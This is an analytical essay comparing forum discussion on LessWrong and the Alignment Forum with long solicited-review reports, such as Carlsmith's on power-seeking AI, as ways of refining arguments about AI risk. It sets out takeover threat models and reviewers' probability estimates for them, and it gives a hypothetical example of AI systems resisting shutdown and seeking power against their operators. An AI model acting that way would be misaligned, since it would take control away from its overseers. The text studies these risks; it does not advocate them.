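# Forum discussion and long single-author reports as ways of refining arguments about AI risk

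## The two formats, and what it means to refine an argument

For about two decades, a growing number of researchers and writers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. They have developed their arguments mainly in two formats. One is public discussion on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where an author publishes a post and readers criticise it in the comments. The other is the long report, which one author spends many months writing and chosen reviewers usually read in draft. People who care about these arguments disagree about which format improves them more, and in what ways.

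The argument is usually a chain of premises: companies will build AI systems capable enough to plan and act in the world; some of these systems will have goals their makers did not intend; for many such goals, gaining power is a useful step; and people will fail to notice or correct the problem in time. Authors divide the argument into different numbers of premises and assign them very different probabilities.

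### LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well. According to the site's FAQ, the community's interest in AI came from Yudkowsky, whose essays drew in many readers who also cared about AI safety.

Anyone can read the site, and opening an account takes less than 30 seconds. Moderators look at every new post and decide whether it belongs on the front page or only on the author's personal blog. They also check new users' first posts and comments, and reject some. The moderators screen for quality and fit, but nobody referees the argument before it appears.

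Readers can comment below a post or reply to another comment, and the software indents each reply beneath the comment it answers. A post and all the comments under it form a thread, and a series of comments in which each answers the one before is a reply chain. A busy thread has many chains, and two people can argue at length in one without noticing that somebody has settled their point in another.

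Readers also vote, and the votes add up to a score called karma. LessWrong asks users to vote up what they want to see more of. A user's karma is the sum of the scores on everything they have written, and it determines how much their votes count. In the table of vote strengths by jimrandomh and other contributors, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point from a newcomer and 2 from a user with 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 6 at 1,000 karma, 9 at 10,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000. One strong vote from a user with 10,000 karma cancels nine ordinary votes from newcomers. Vote strength grows more slowly at higher karma, so going from 10,000 to 500,000 karma does not quite double a strong vote.

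These scores affect the quality of arguments because they influence what people read. The front page ranks recent posts by a formula that balances karma against age, so a popular post stays visible for longer and more potential critics see it. One user complained under the FAQ that early comments collect votes, stay at the top and then collect more, while good late comments go unread. The user proposed ranking comments by votes per view, and a staff member promised to raise the matter with the team. If the complaint is right, a comment that points out an error three weeks after publication is less likely to be read, even if the error is serious.

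Karma is a poor guide to whether readers think a claim is true. In 2022 LessWrong added a second vote on comments, for agreement and disagreement. The EA Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism movement, later adopted the feature. According to its guide, agreement votes there affect neither karma nor the order of comments, so a reader can upvote a comment and also vote that they disagree with it.

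Authors can edit a post at any time after publishing it, and they have some control over the criticism it receives. Once they have 2,000 karma, they can delete comments on their own front-page posts and ban particular users from commenting there. They need only 50 karma to do this on their personal blog posts.

LessWrong is still active in 2026. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure runs it, along with a conference venue and Lightcone Commons, a platform for coordinating donors. The nonprofit relies heavily on donations, and its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* had raised $1,457,155 of a $2 million goal on one donation site. By March 2026 LessWrong had revised its rules on AI-written text. The old guideline asked authors who used AI assistance to spend at least one minute on every 50 words and to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand. It also told them to avoid the typical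 style of an AI assistant, which in practice amounted to a ban. The moderators admitted they had enforced it far more consistently on new users than on established ones.

### The Alignment Forum

Alignment is the problem of making powerful AI systems pursue aims that fit human values. The team behind LessWrong launched the AI Alignment Forum, a separate site for alignment research, on 29 October 2018, after a trial version in July. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, according to the EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*.

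The two sites share their code and database and differ mainly in who may post. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, put the number of members at 50 to 100. Members post and comment directly, and the software copies what they write to LessWrong. They can also promote a LessWrong post or comment to the Forum. Submissions from anyone else enter a queue, and the submitter should hear back within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if the answer is no. Meanwhile, the submission appears on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss it, and the administrators consider that discussion when they decide.

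Membership is hard to get. Working on alignment professionally is not enough, and the usual route is to write good material on LessWrong until several members want the writer admitted. In a reply to the LessWrong post *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a Forum administrator wrote that the team accepts almost no applications. Instead, the team periodically starts its own rounds of invitations and uses applications as background information when deciding whom to invite.

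Anyone who posts on the forums can receive criticism, but the amount varies widely. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) explains why good behaviour in current models had not removed the author's worry about future ones. It reached 416 points on LessWrong and 137 on the Alignment Forum, which keeps its own karma, and it drew 100 comments. *"Prosaic AI alignment": 10 years later* (Morgan S, 2026), which looks back at a well-known essay in the field, had 14 points and no comments soon after publication.

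### Long reports

A long report sets out a whole argument, from its premises to its conclusion, in a document at least as long as a book chapter. It usually has one author, who often works for a research organisation or a funder, or lives on a grant. After months of reading and drafting, the author sends the draft to people who know the subject. Sometimes the author or the funder also asks named people to write full critiques, a practice known as solicited review. The author then revises the draft and publishes it as a PDF or a web page.

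Several of the best-known reports on AI risk came from Open Philanthropy, including Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. The organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, though older reports still carry the old name (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It began as a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and has helped them give away more than $4 billion. It has funded work on AI safety since 2015. Funding on that scale lets an author work full-time on one argument, which very few forum commenters can do.

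A finished report has a single text and one person responsible for it, so a critic knows which version to attack and whom to write to. But once the report is out and the grant has ended, the author may have no time and little reason to revise it again.

In practice the formats mix. Writers post reports on the forums and ask for comments, as Carlsmith did with a draft. Forum posts can also become longer works. LessWrong lets authors join posts into an ordered series, or sequence, and Yudkowsky's early sequences grew into a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The post by evhub began as an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, and evhub thanked 19 named colleagues and other researchers for discussion and feedback they gave before it was public. So the place where a text is finally published is a poor guide to what improved it. Review before publication deserves the credit for a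 mistake that a chosen reviewer caught in a draft, even if the draft later became a forum post, and public discussion deserves it for a mistake that a stranger caught in the comments under a report.

### Refinement

Refining an argument means making it more precise, correcting an error in it or changing it to answer an objection. Forums and reports also do three other things that are easy to confuse with refinement.

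Producing new ideas is one of them. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, argued in *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019) that commenting on other people's work is a productive way to do research. By this account, Wei Dai's best ideas came from mailing lists and forums. Commenting gave a reason to read the latest work closely, and fragments from different threads sometimes combined into something new. This is good testimony about where ideas come from, but it is one person's, and Wei Dai suspected that others might find that commenting takes more effort. It does not show whether the arguments already under discussion improved.

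Readers may also value new ideas more than repairs to old ones. During the Alignment Forum's trial period, its team asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical research scored 4.4, and clearer explanations or summaries of existing research scored 3.7. Informal discussion of the most basic questions about advanced AI, the category closest to the argument for AI risk, scored 3.3. The sample is very small and dates from 2018, and a score of 3.7 still suggests interest, but an author who wanted attention would have had some reason to write something new.

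Refining an argument is also different from making it more persuasive, and can even make it less so. An author who removes a vivid example after finding that it is false has improved the argument but may well convince fewer people. LessWrong's commenting guidelines include the advice to "aim to explain, not persuade", though users may not always follow it. The moderators apply a similar test when they choose posts for the front page.

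Two people can come to agree without refining the argument, because one of them is tired or defers to the other's reputation. They can also refine the argument and still disagree, as an invented example illustrates.

Suppose that Marta writes: "Advanced AI systems will resist being switched off, so people will lose control of them." She puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30%, and Owen puts it at 2%. Owen points out that chess programs play far better than any human and that nobody has trouble closing one. Marta accepts this and rewrites her sentence as three claims:

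1. Companies will build systems that plan over weeks or months and understand that people can switch them off.
2. If so, training will leave some of these systems with goals that a shutdown would frustrate.
3. If both of these hold, the operators will fail to regain control in time.

Chess programs do not meet the description in the first claim, so the objection no longer applies. Marta and Owen now each put a probability on every claim, given the ones before it, and multiply:

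Marta: 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.30

Owen: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.02

Marta is still at 30% and Owen at 2%, but the argument no longer covers a case that it used to get wrong, and they can see that they disagree only about the second claim. That claim is their crux, meaning that a change of mind about it would change the conclusion. Before the rewrite, neither could have said which experiment to run, but they could now design one that bears directly on their dispute by testing how training affects a system's response to shutdown.

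### Four measures

The first measure is the number and seriousness of the errors that critics find. An error may be a false factual claim, a step that does not follow, or an ambiguous term that makes a weak claim look strong. Raw counts can mislead, because critics have more to find in a careless post than in a careful report, and they will find nothing in a text that nobody reads closely.

The second is whether the author fixes those errors in the text itself. On a forum, an author often concedes a commenter's good objection in a reply but leaves the post unchanged, so someone who reads only the post picks up the mistake. The same happens with a report when its author accepts a reviewer's point in correspondence but never issues a new version.

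The third is how far disagreements narrow. They can narrow in size, when two people's estimates move closer together, or in scope, when they find they disagree about fewer claims than they had thought. Marta and Owen narrowed theirs only in scope. Narrowing in scope is the better sign of refinement, because estimates can converge just because one person defers to the other.

The last is the effort a newcomer needs to reach the current version of the argument and the main objections to it. An argument can improve a great deal in places where no newcomer will look. In a comment on the Alignment Forum's FAQ, one user described starting out in late 2021 and taking the page's list of four introductory series literally. The user began with the first, *Embedded Agency*, found it a confusing introduction, and did not realise there was much else worth reading. Another user added that the list was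 by then even more out of date, with nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. A member of the site's staff agreed that it needed an update and offered to use almost any paragraph someone sent.

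## Public discussion compared with review before publication

Before an academic journal publishes a paper, an editor normally asks one to three specialists, known as referees, to report on it, and then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. Forum posts appear without this review, and the reviewers of a long report, unlike referees, usually have no power to stop publication. The argument over whether journals or open discussion catch more mistakes is therefore relevant to both formats.

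### Wei Dai's case for open discussion

In 2017 Wei Dai argued on LessWrong that online discussion works better than peer review before publication. The argument began as a reply to people who said peer review saves time because researchers would otherwise be overwhelmed by work from cranks and from people repeating ideas already refuted. Wei Dai answered that forum readers can spot such work with little effort. They can judge articles in their own specialty directly, and for anything else they look at the votes and comments before deciding whether to read on.

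Wei Dai saw several advantages in public discussion over journals. Each specialist can see all the work in the field before anyone has filtered it. A promising piece needs only one specialist to recognise it, because that person's comment draws in the others. And since every comment is public, anyone who makes a careless one faces personal consequences. Wei Dai thought the system worked reasonably well on LessWrong, but gave no figures.

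Two years later, in *Forum participation as a research strategy*, Wei Dai recommended commenting both as a source of ideas and as a way to learn. Someone who reads a post intending to question it soon notices what they do not know, and the fear of asking something stupid gives them a strong reason to learn it. An argument that Wei Dai first made in reply to one post sometimes turned out to apply more widely and became a post of its own. Wei Dai offered this as advice to individual researchers and treated the question of whether posts are a good way for a whole field to communicate as a separate one.

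The 2017 conclusion was about sorting work into what people should ignore and what they should look at. Refining an argument also requires finding its errors, and a reader can correctly judge a post to be promising and recommend it without noticing a bad step in its reasoning. Wei Dai's premises may therefore hold for sorting but not for finding errors.

### Who does the first sorting

An academic in the 2017 thread denied that cranks are easy to detect. The commenter reported that it took so much effort that academics gave up, and reported having given up on LessWrong too. Wei Dai conceded that the effort might be too much for people with academic jobs who can only join online discussions on the side, and suggested they could look only at posts that already had many votes or praise from someone they trusted.

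The advice to read only what others have upvoted is sensible for a busy person, but it abandons the premise that specialists see the field unfiltered. Voters have already filtered it, and many of them are not specialists. If no early reader happens to like a good post, the people best able to judge it never see it.

Some well-placed critics may not join a forum discussion. A commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that research groups such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had dozens of researchers, who could get most of the same benefits by talking to colleagues. The commenter thought many of them would avoid a forum because they would find it too noisy. Wei Dai thought forums at least compared well with workshops, because a reader can skip a dull post without hurting anyone's feelings.

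### Looking for promise and looking for flaws

Wei Dai's claim that one specialist is enough is persuasive when the task is to recognise good work. At a journal, one hostile referee can get a paper rejected. An unusual idea has more chances on a forum, because indifferent readers do little harm as long as one enthusiast speaks up. The claim is less persuasive for finding errors, because somebody has to go looking for them.

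One commenter in the 2017 thread had published an article that two anonymous referees greatly improved by finding important flaws. The journal had given the referees questions to answer and expected a couple of pages from each. The commenter thought the same two people might have ignored the article if it had simply been posted online. This is one person's experience, but no one on a forum has the job of reading a particular post to the end and saying what is wrong with it. A reader who doubts the argument can leave without telling the author why.

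Forum writers often have more readers than academics do. In the 2019 discussion, a regular commenter described meeting a man from the Czech Republic who had probably read more words by the commenter than by the philosopher William MacAskill. But most forum readers never post, so they may absorb or reject an argument without improving it.

### Reputation, candour and status

Commenting publicly can harm careless critics, as Wei Dai said, but it can also harm careful ones, especially when the critic is junior and the author is well known. Wei Dai gave some evidence of this in the 2019 discussion, remarking that people discuss half-formed ideas more readily in private, and that one reason to attend workshops was to hear opinions people do not share online. An objection made only in private cannot correct a public post. An anonymous referee can raise it safely, though anonymity also protects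 lazy or unfair referees.

Status also attracts contributors. One prominent LessWrong user said in the 2017 thread that they came up with smart things to say only in return for status, and that it was very discouraging to post something exciting and get no response. Wei Dai reported a similar motive. Updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's account of how a rational agent should choose, would probably not exist without the motivation and feedback from forums and mailing lists.

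If status matters this much, critics will tend to respond to widely read posts, because an objection to a famous post may get hundreds of votes, while an equally good objection to a post that six people have read gets almost none.

The user who made the confession wanted the rewards to include academic credibility, including peer review. Another replied that peer review mostly encourages people to trade favours. Wei Dai worried that a community which rewarded publication would end up counting papers, since that is easier than finding out whether they did any good. Wei Dai also suspected that online discussion works partly because no money depends on it, and that it would become politicised if funders based grants on it. Wei Dai thought the best one could hope for was a range of institutions with different faults, so that they would not all miss the same things.

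### Ideas that need long work

One commenter on the 2019 post thought that many fields have plenty of ideas but nobody knows which ones matter. In those fields, the useful contribution is to take one idea and show that it works, which often requires more solitary work than someone can do in the time it takes to write a comment. The commenter compared estimating a city's population by discussion with taking a census. Discussion makes better use of what people already know, but a census more or less settles the question. Someone else cited the programmers' saying that enough eyes make all bugs shallow, and argued that an idea that has survived many critics with different assumptions may be sounder than anything one person could produce alone. Wei Dai agreed that the advice to comment more did not apply to every field.

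Arguments about AI risk contain claims of both types. People can debate whether power is useful for most goals by reasoning alone. They need experiments to learn how training affects a system's response to shutdown, which was the crux between Marta and Owen. Someone also has to fit the premises together, define the terms consistently, and work out what follows if one premise is weaker than it looked. This work takes months, even though it needs no new data. Comments can test the result, but a series of comments seems unlikely to produce it.

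### Publishing first and reviewing afterwards

In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, the philosophers of science Heesen and Bright (2021) argue that academics should abolish peer review before publication. Scientists would decide for themselves when a paper is ready and put it online, where it would count as published. Other scientists would send questions and comments, publicly or privately, and the author would post updated versions in response. Journals would remain as curated collections of papers that are already published, and would still use referees to choose them.

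Heesen and Bright judge the two systems by how efficiently each produces knowledge, and set most questions of fairness aside. They assume that scientists want credit from their peers, that the first to publish a discovery gets it, and that a norm of sharing results would survive the change. They find that some likely effects favour their proposal, such as the end of long delays during which other people cannot build on a finished paper, and they expect little change in other areas. Because they find no effect that clearly favours the present system, they do not need to weigh the effects against each other. They point to parts of mathematics and physics where scientists already treat an online preprint as the real publication.

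Where evidence is missing, Heesen and Bright provisionally treat an effect as neutral, and they admit that this leaves their conclusion quite uncertain. One open question that matters a great deal for forums is whether unknown authors would get less of a hearing without anonymous refereeing, since people in an open system might read only those who are already prominent.

Another worry is that scientists would spend less time reading one another's work if nobody made them review it. Heesen and Bright count this as a benefit of their proposal, since reviewing takes many hours that scientists could spend on research. That reasoning seems weaker for AI risk, where much of the subject consists of long arguments with few decisive experiments, so checking other people's reasoning is a large part of the research.

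The proposal keeps referees but moves them to a later stage, so it is not a defence of comment sections. In a post on the blog The Sooty Empiric, *Journal Prestige Advice for Graduate Students* (2026), Bright was still sceptical of journals as guides to quality, but added that under present incentives a scholar who never tries to get a paper through peer review may be sending a bad signal about its quality.

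### Counting readers

A large crowd can judge a paper more reliably than two referees, as a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows. Suppose each reviewer has a 0.6 probability of correctly judging whether a paper is sound, and the reviewers judge independently. The majority in a group of three is then right with probability 0.65, and in a group of 21 with probability 0.83. This probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

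The result depends on its assumptions. If each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of 21 only 17% of the time, so adding people makes the verdict worse. The result also assumes that people judge independently, which forum voters rarely do, since they can usually see a post's score and other people's comments before they vote.

Finding a flaw is easier than winning a vote in one respect, because a single reader who sees the flaw and explains it clearly may be enough. An invented example shows how much then depends on where the readers go. Suppose that each careful reader spots a given flaw with probability 0.3. One reader misses it with probability 0.7, two independent readers both miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7, and so on. The chance that at least one of *n* readers finds it is

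1 − 0.7ⁿ

which comes to 0.30 for one reader, 0.51 for two, 0.83 for five and 0.999 for twenty.

Suppose a forum has 100 posts, each with one flaw, and its users have time for 195 careful readings in total. Five of the posts are popular and 95 are not. The table compares three ways of using those readings.

| Readings per popular post | Readings per other post | Flaws found in the 5 popular posts | Flaws found in the other 95 | Total |
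|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5.0 | 28.5 | 33.5 |
| 5 | 1 or 2 | 4.2 | 44.3 | 48.4 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2.6 | 47.4 | 50.0 |

Readers find about 33 flaws when they concentrate on popular posts and about 50 when they spread the same effort evenly across all posts. The twentieth reading of a popular post raises the chance of finding its flaw by about 0.0003, while the second reading of a neglected post raises it by 0.21, roughly 600 times as much.

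A forum has some reason to concentrate its readings on popular posts, because an error in a post that everyone reads does more damage. The middle row of the table shows that this justifies only a little concentration. With five readings for each popular post, the forum still finds most of the flaws in those posts and misses hardly any more in the others. Going from five readings to twenty is worthwhile only if an error in a popular post matters about 19 times as much as an error in another post. That may be true of a few founding texts, but hardly of whatever is popular in a given week.

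The formula also treats readers as independent, but people who share a forum have often read the same essays and absorbed the same assumptions. If 40 of the 100 flaws in the example rest on an assumption that every reader shares, nobody can see them. If each reader spots each of the other 60 with probability 0.5, a single reading still finds a flaw 30% of the time on average, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. An observer who looked only at posts with one reader therefore could not tell this forum from the earlier one. But twenty readers now find the flaw in a post with probability 0.6, compared with 0.999 under the original formula. The lopsided forum finds between 31 and 32 flaws and the even one about 44, and extra readers cannot take either above 60.

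At that point, one outsider adds more than any number of further regulars. Suppose an outsider does not share the regulars' assumption and has a 0.3 chance of spotting any flaw, including the hidden ones. After twenty regulars have read a post, the outsider adds 0.12 to the chance of finding its flaw, while a twenty-first regular adds practically nothing. An author or editor who picks reviewers can look for an outsider, whereas a forum depends on one turning up. An editor who picks two referees from the same school of thought loses this advantage.

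All the numbers here are invented, and the true figure may be far from 0.3. Researchers disagree about how well peer review controls quality in practice, and Heesen and Bright describe the evidence as mixed at best. But the comparison between uneven and even reading does not depend on the exact figure, as long as a single reader often misses things.

### The Alignment Journal

People who work on AI alignment have complained for years about patchy review. *Review AI Alignment posts* reports that many in the field wanted more review, but the subject was so young that it was hard to agree on standards, which made an official process difficult to set up. In 2026 a group led by Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay founded the Alignment Journal to provide one. They said that posting online is extremely fast and a few pieces attract deep scrutiny, but that feedback is very uneven, as in the example of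 the lopsided forum, with little expert review for anything except the most popular work. Their journal is meant to fix this by assigning paid readers to papers.

The organisers had already tried paying referees on a small scale. The journal's forerunner, the Proceedings of ILIAD, was meant to bridge the gap between the Alignment Forum and academia, and its first issue contained nine workshop papers. For a second issue, tied to the ODYSSEY conference in Berkeley in August 2025, the organisers offered referees $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. Papers received two and a half reviews on average, which put the cost at about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but referees were slower to answer the authors' replies after the conference. The organisers could not tell whether the money or the conference deadline had made the first reports prompt. When they described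 the trial, they had not yet paid the referees or asked them what they thought of it.

For the journal itself, the founders initially proposed paying referees $100 plus $20 per page, doubled for an excellent review, with $100 more for each week that a report arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. They thought it reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 per paper on referees, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They also warned that referees might quarrel over which reviews count as excellent, editors might favour their friends, and some government employees and foreign students may not accept the money.

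Payment by the page makes long reports expensive to review. At those rates, one ordinary review of a 150-page report would cost $3,100, more than the average total budget for a paper. The founders accept that editors will favour short papers, since referees work harder on long ones, and they suggest adjusting the page count in unusual cases. A funder who wants specialists to read a book-length argument about AI risk will probably still have to recruit and pay them separately, as happened with Carlsmith's report.

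Each accepted paper also carries one referee's account of its strengths and weaknesses, which the founders first called a reviewer abstract and later a review summary. They preferred this to publishing the whole exchange between referees and authors because they expected public review to make people less honest and more defensive. Readers would also have to follow a long conversation to learn which objections survived. For the ODYSSEY trial, referees were instructed to write 150 to 500 words, describe specific deficiencies and avoid an overall verdict.

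One of the trial's papers, by Abram Demski, was about updateless decision theory, so an idea that Wei Dai credits partly to forums has now gone through formal review. In the reviewer abstract, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann points out that Demski's theorems rest on strong assumptions, including that different instances of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. A newcomer learns this before starting on the mathematics, whereas on a forum the same warning might be far down in the comments. Authors have some influence over the abstract, since they may withdraw the paper if they and the referees cannot agree on the wording. That could tempt a referee to soften a criticism, though the organisers saw very little conflict in the trial.

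The Alignment Journal also borrows from forums. It announces papers under review and lets any researcher volunteer to referee one, which draws on the same personal interest that leads people to comment on posts. Referees stay anonymous during the discussion, and the journal plans to publish their names by default if it accepts the paper. It also requires authors to put a preprint online before they submit, which brings it close to the system Heesen and Bright want. Unlike their proposal, it treats the published article as a permanent version of record, so an author who later finds a mistake cannot simply replace the text.

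The journal's scope suits some arguments about AI risk better than others. A submission must make a claim that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, and a conceptual argument qualifies if it is "precise enough to be wrong". The editors welcome refutations of published results, so critics can earn formal credit for finding errors. They also accept work that joins existing ideas together, even if it is not strictly new. But they reject some submissions without sending them to referees, including "surveys without deep synthesis" and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. For now, they are also unlikely to review work on governance or the effects of AI on society. A report on whether power-seeking follows from most goals might therefore fit, but a full case for catastrophe would be harder to place because it includes premises about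 what companies and governments will do.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October that anyone could now submit. Until then, the editors had invited selected authors. That day the journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. Three of the nine referee places were filled. Two papers had no referees yet, while a broad review of the weaknesses in proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI had two of the three it needed. Four papers are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show that offering referees money does not fill the places at once.

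Automated review could spread attention more cheaply. The best evidence the Alignment Journal cites comes from the 2026 conference of the AAAI, a large AI society, which gave each of its 22,977 fully reviewed submissions a clearly labelled AI review for less than $1. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the widest gap on finding technical errors. They rated the AI worse for dwelling on minor points and making technical mistakes of its own, and in written comments they most often complained that it judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught things humans would struggle to catch, and about 49% said it had missed things humans would catch. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented.

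The conference's researchers also used a language model to insert mistakes into 120 accepted papers from the previous year, then checked whether an AI reviewer pointed out each one. Their multi-stage system's detection rate was on average 21 percentage points higher than a single prompt's. No human referees took the same test, so it doesn't show whether humans or the AI system would find more mistakes.

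In the invented forum, having one AI read every post would raise the lopsided total from about 33 flaws to about 53, if the AI spotted each flaw with probability 0.3, independently of the human readers. This would cost less than $100 at the conference's price. A second reading by the same model would add less, because it would probably miss many of the same flaws, and twenty such readings would be far less useful than readings by twenty different people. Referees who all consult one model could lose their independence in the same way. The journal's editors will let referees use any AI tools they like, but plan to withhold the journal's own AI report until each referee has submitted a first review.

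## A long report and its solicited reviews

Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI got careful readings from more than a dozen reviewers who had agreed to finish it, which few forum posts get. The reviewers answered the same questions about every step of the argument. Most of their answers are public, as are Carlsmith's replies and later versions of the report, so anyone can check what the reviewers objected to and how much of it he acted on.

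### Six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) tried to state the main argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe as a list of premises and estimate how likely each one is. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy and made a draft public in April 2021.

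The argument is about what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to pursue objectives. They are also strategically aware, meaning that this model is reasonably accurate about what they would gain by holding power over people.

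Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
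| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit the premises. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and he told forum readers that optimistic and pessimistic settings gave anything from 0.1% to 40%.

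He also explained that his 20% probability against strong incentives came mainly from the chance that collections of narrow systems will do most of the work. On alignment difficulty, he was unsure how hard it would be to remove power-seeking tendencies, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone deployed them. On disempowerment, he pointed out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of humanity losing control of the world.

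Writing the report changed his thinking before any reviews came in. When a forum reader asked what he had changed his mind about, he gave several examples. He had come to think that systems without all three APS properties might cover a great many uses of AI. He had been treating alignment as the problem of giving a system goals that would be safe however capable it became, but now thought it might be enough that the system does not seek power in the situations it actually encounters. He had also noticed that his belief in a race to the bottom on safety rested on an abstract model that would apply equally well to the drug industry. A commenter on Wei Dai's post compared this sort of solitary work to taking a census.

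Because the premises have fixed wording, other people can check and reuse them. One critic on a forum complained that Carlsmith had allowed only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another user replied by quoting the premise, which is about strong incentives to build systems with all three properties. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises one by one, with a note that the two sets are closely related but not identical.

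### Twelve public reviews

After the draft came out, Open Philanthropy sent a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, to a range of people. Reviewers could email or call Carlsmith with questions while they read. He would see their answers by default, so that he could improve the next version, but they could also send private remarks to the organiser. Ben Garfinkel's copy includes a request for rough probabilities, because words such as "plausible" are too vague. Aschenbrenner (2021) returned his copy on 10 August.

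Twelve people let Open Philanthropy publish their reviews. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda have all worked on AI risk, Eli Lifland is a forecaster, and Nate Soares was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are academic philosophers. The other two, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

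| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempower-ment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | well under 1% | well under 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
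| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | >77% |

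Soares preferred a version with three premises, and his overall figure comes from that version. He chose the six numbers in his row quickly, for comparison.

Seven reviewers gave estimates below Carlsmith's 5% and five gave estimates above it, and the highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Because the reviewers gave separate numbers as well as totals, readers can see where they disagree. Wallace's total of 2% is lower than Carlsmith's almost entirely because of his 10% on timelines. If APS systems do become possible, Wallace's numbers give a 17% chance that humanity permanently loses power, while Carlsmith's give 8%. The two mainly disagree about when the technology will arrive, so an argument about alignment would be the wrong way to bring them together.

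Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. Two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, account for a factor of 32,000, and the other four together account for a factor of about 7. In his review, Thorstad asked for a more positive case for instrumental convergence, the claim that power would be useful to agents with a wide range of goals. His later paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to the mathematical results used to support that claim.

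The software engineer was most doubtful about high-impact failures, giving them a 10% probability. The engineer expected smaller accidents, often called warning shots, to make people act before the damage reached $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner thought systems would be fairly easy to correct unless one suddenly leapt ahead or many kept up a coordinated deception. He also thought that any systems people failed to correct would probably have only subtly wrong values. Levinstein wanted more discussion of the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily, and Nanda thought the discussion of deployment focused too much on rational costs and benefits and too little on human biases. These complaints are specific enough for an author to act on.

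The shared vocabulary did not work perfectly. Lifland and Thorstad both wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness, and the computer scientist was uneasy about the definition of APS systems. Soares said he was using his own concept of a dangerous system. So when two reviewers gave different probabilities for a premise, they may partly have been judging different claims. Carlsmith had warned of this in the report, and said the premises were not precise enough for a prediction market.

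Some of the reviewers already knew the argument. Garfinkel and Soares were among the 22 people Carlsmith thanked for comments on earlier stages. He also admitted that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. Asking philosophers and an outside computer scientist for full reviews partly corrected for this and brought in several of the lowest estimates.

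### The objection to multiplying

Two of the reviewers with the highest estimates thought the report's structure had lowered its probability estimate. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter (2021) described Carlsmith's argument as conjunctive, meaning that all its premises must be true for the conclusion to follow. The probability of the conclusion is then found by multiplying probabilities for the premises, so adding premises can only lower it.

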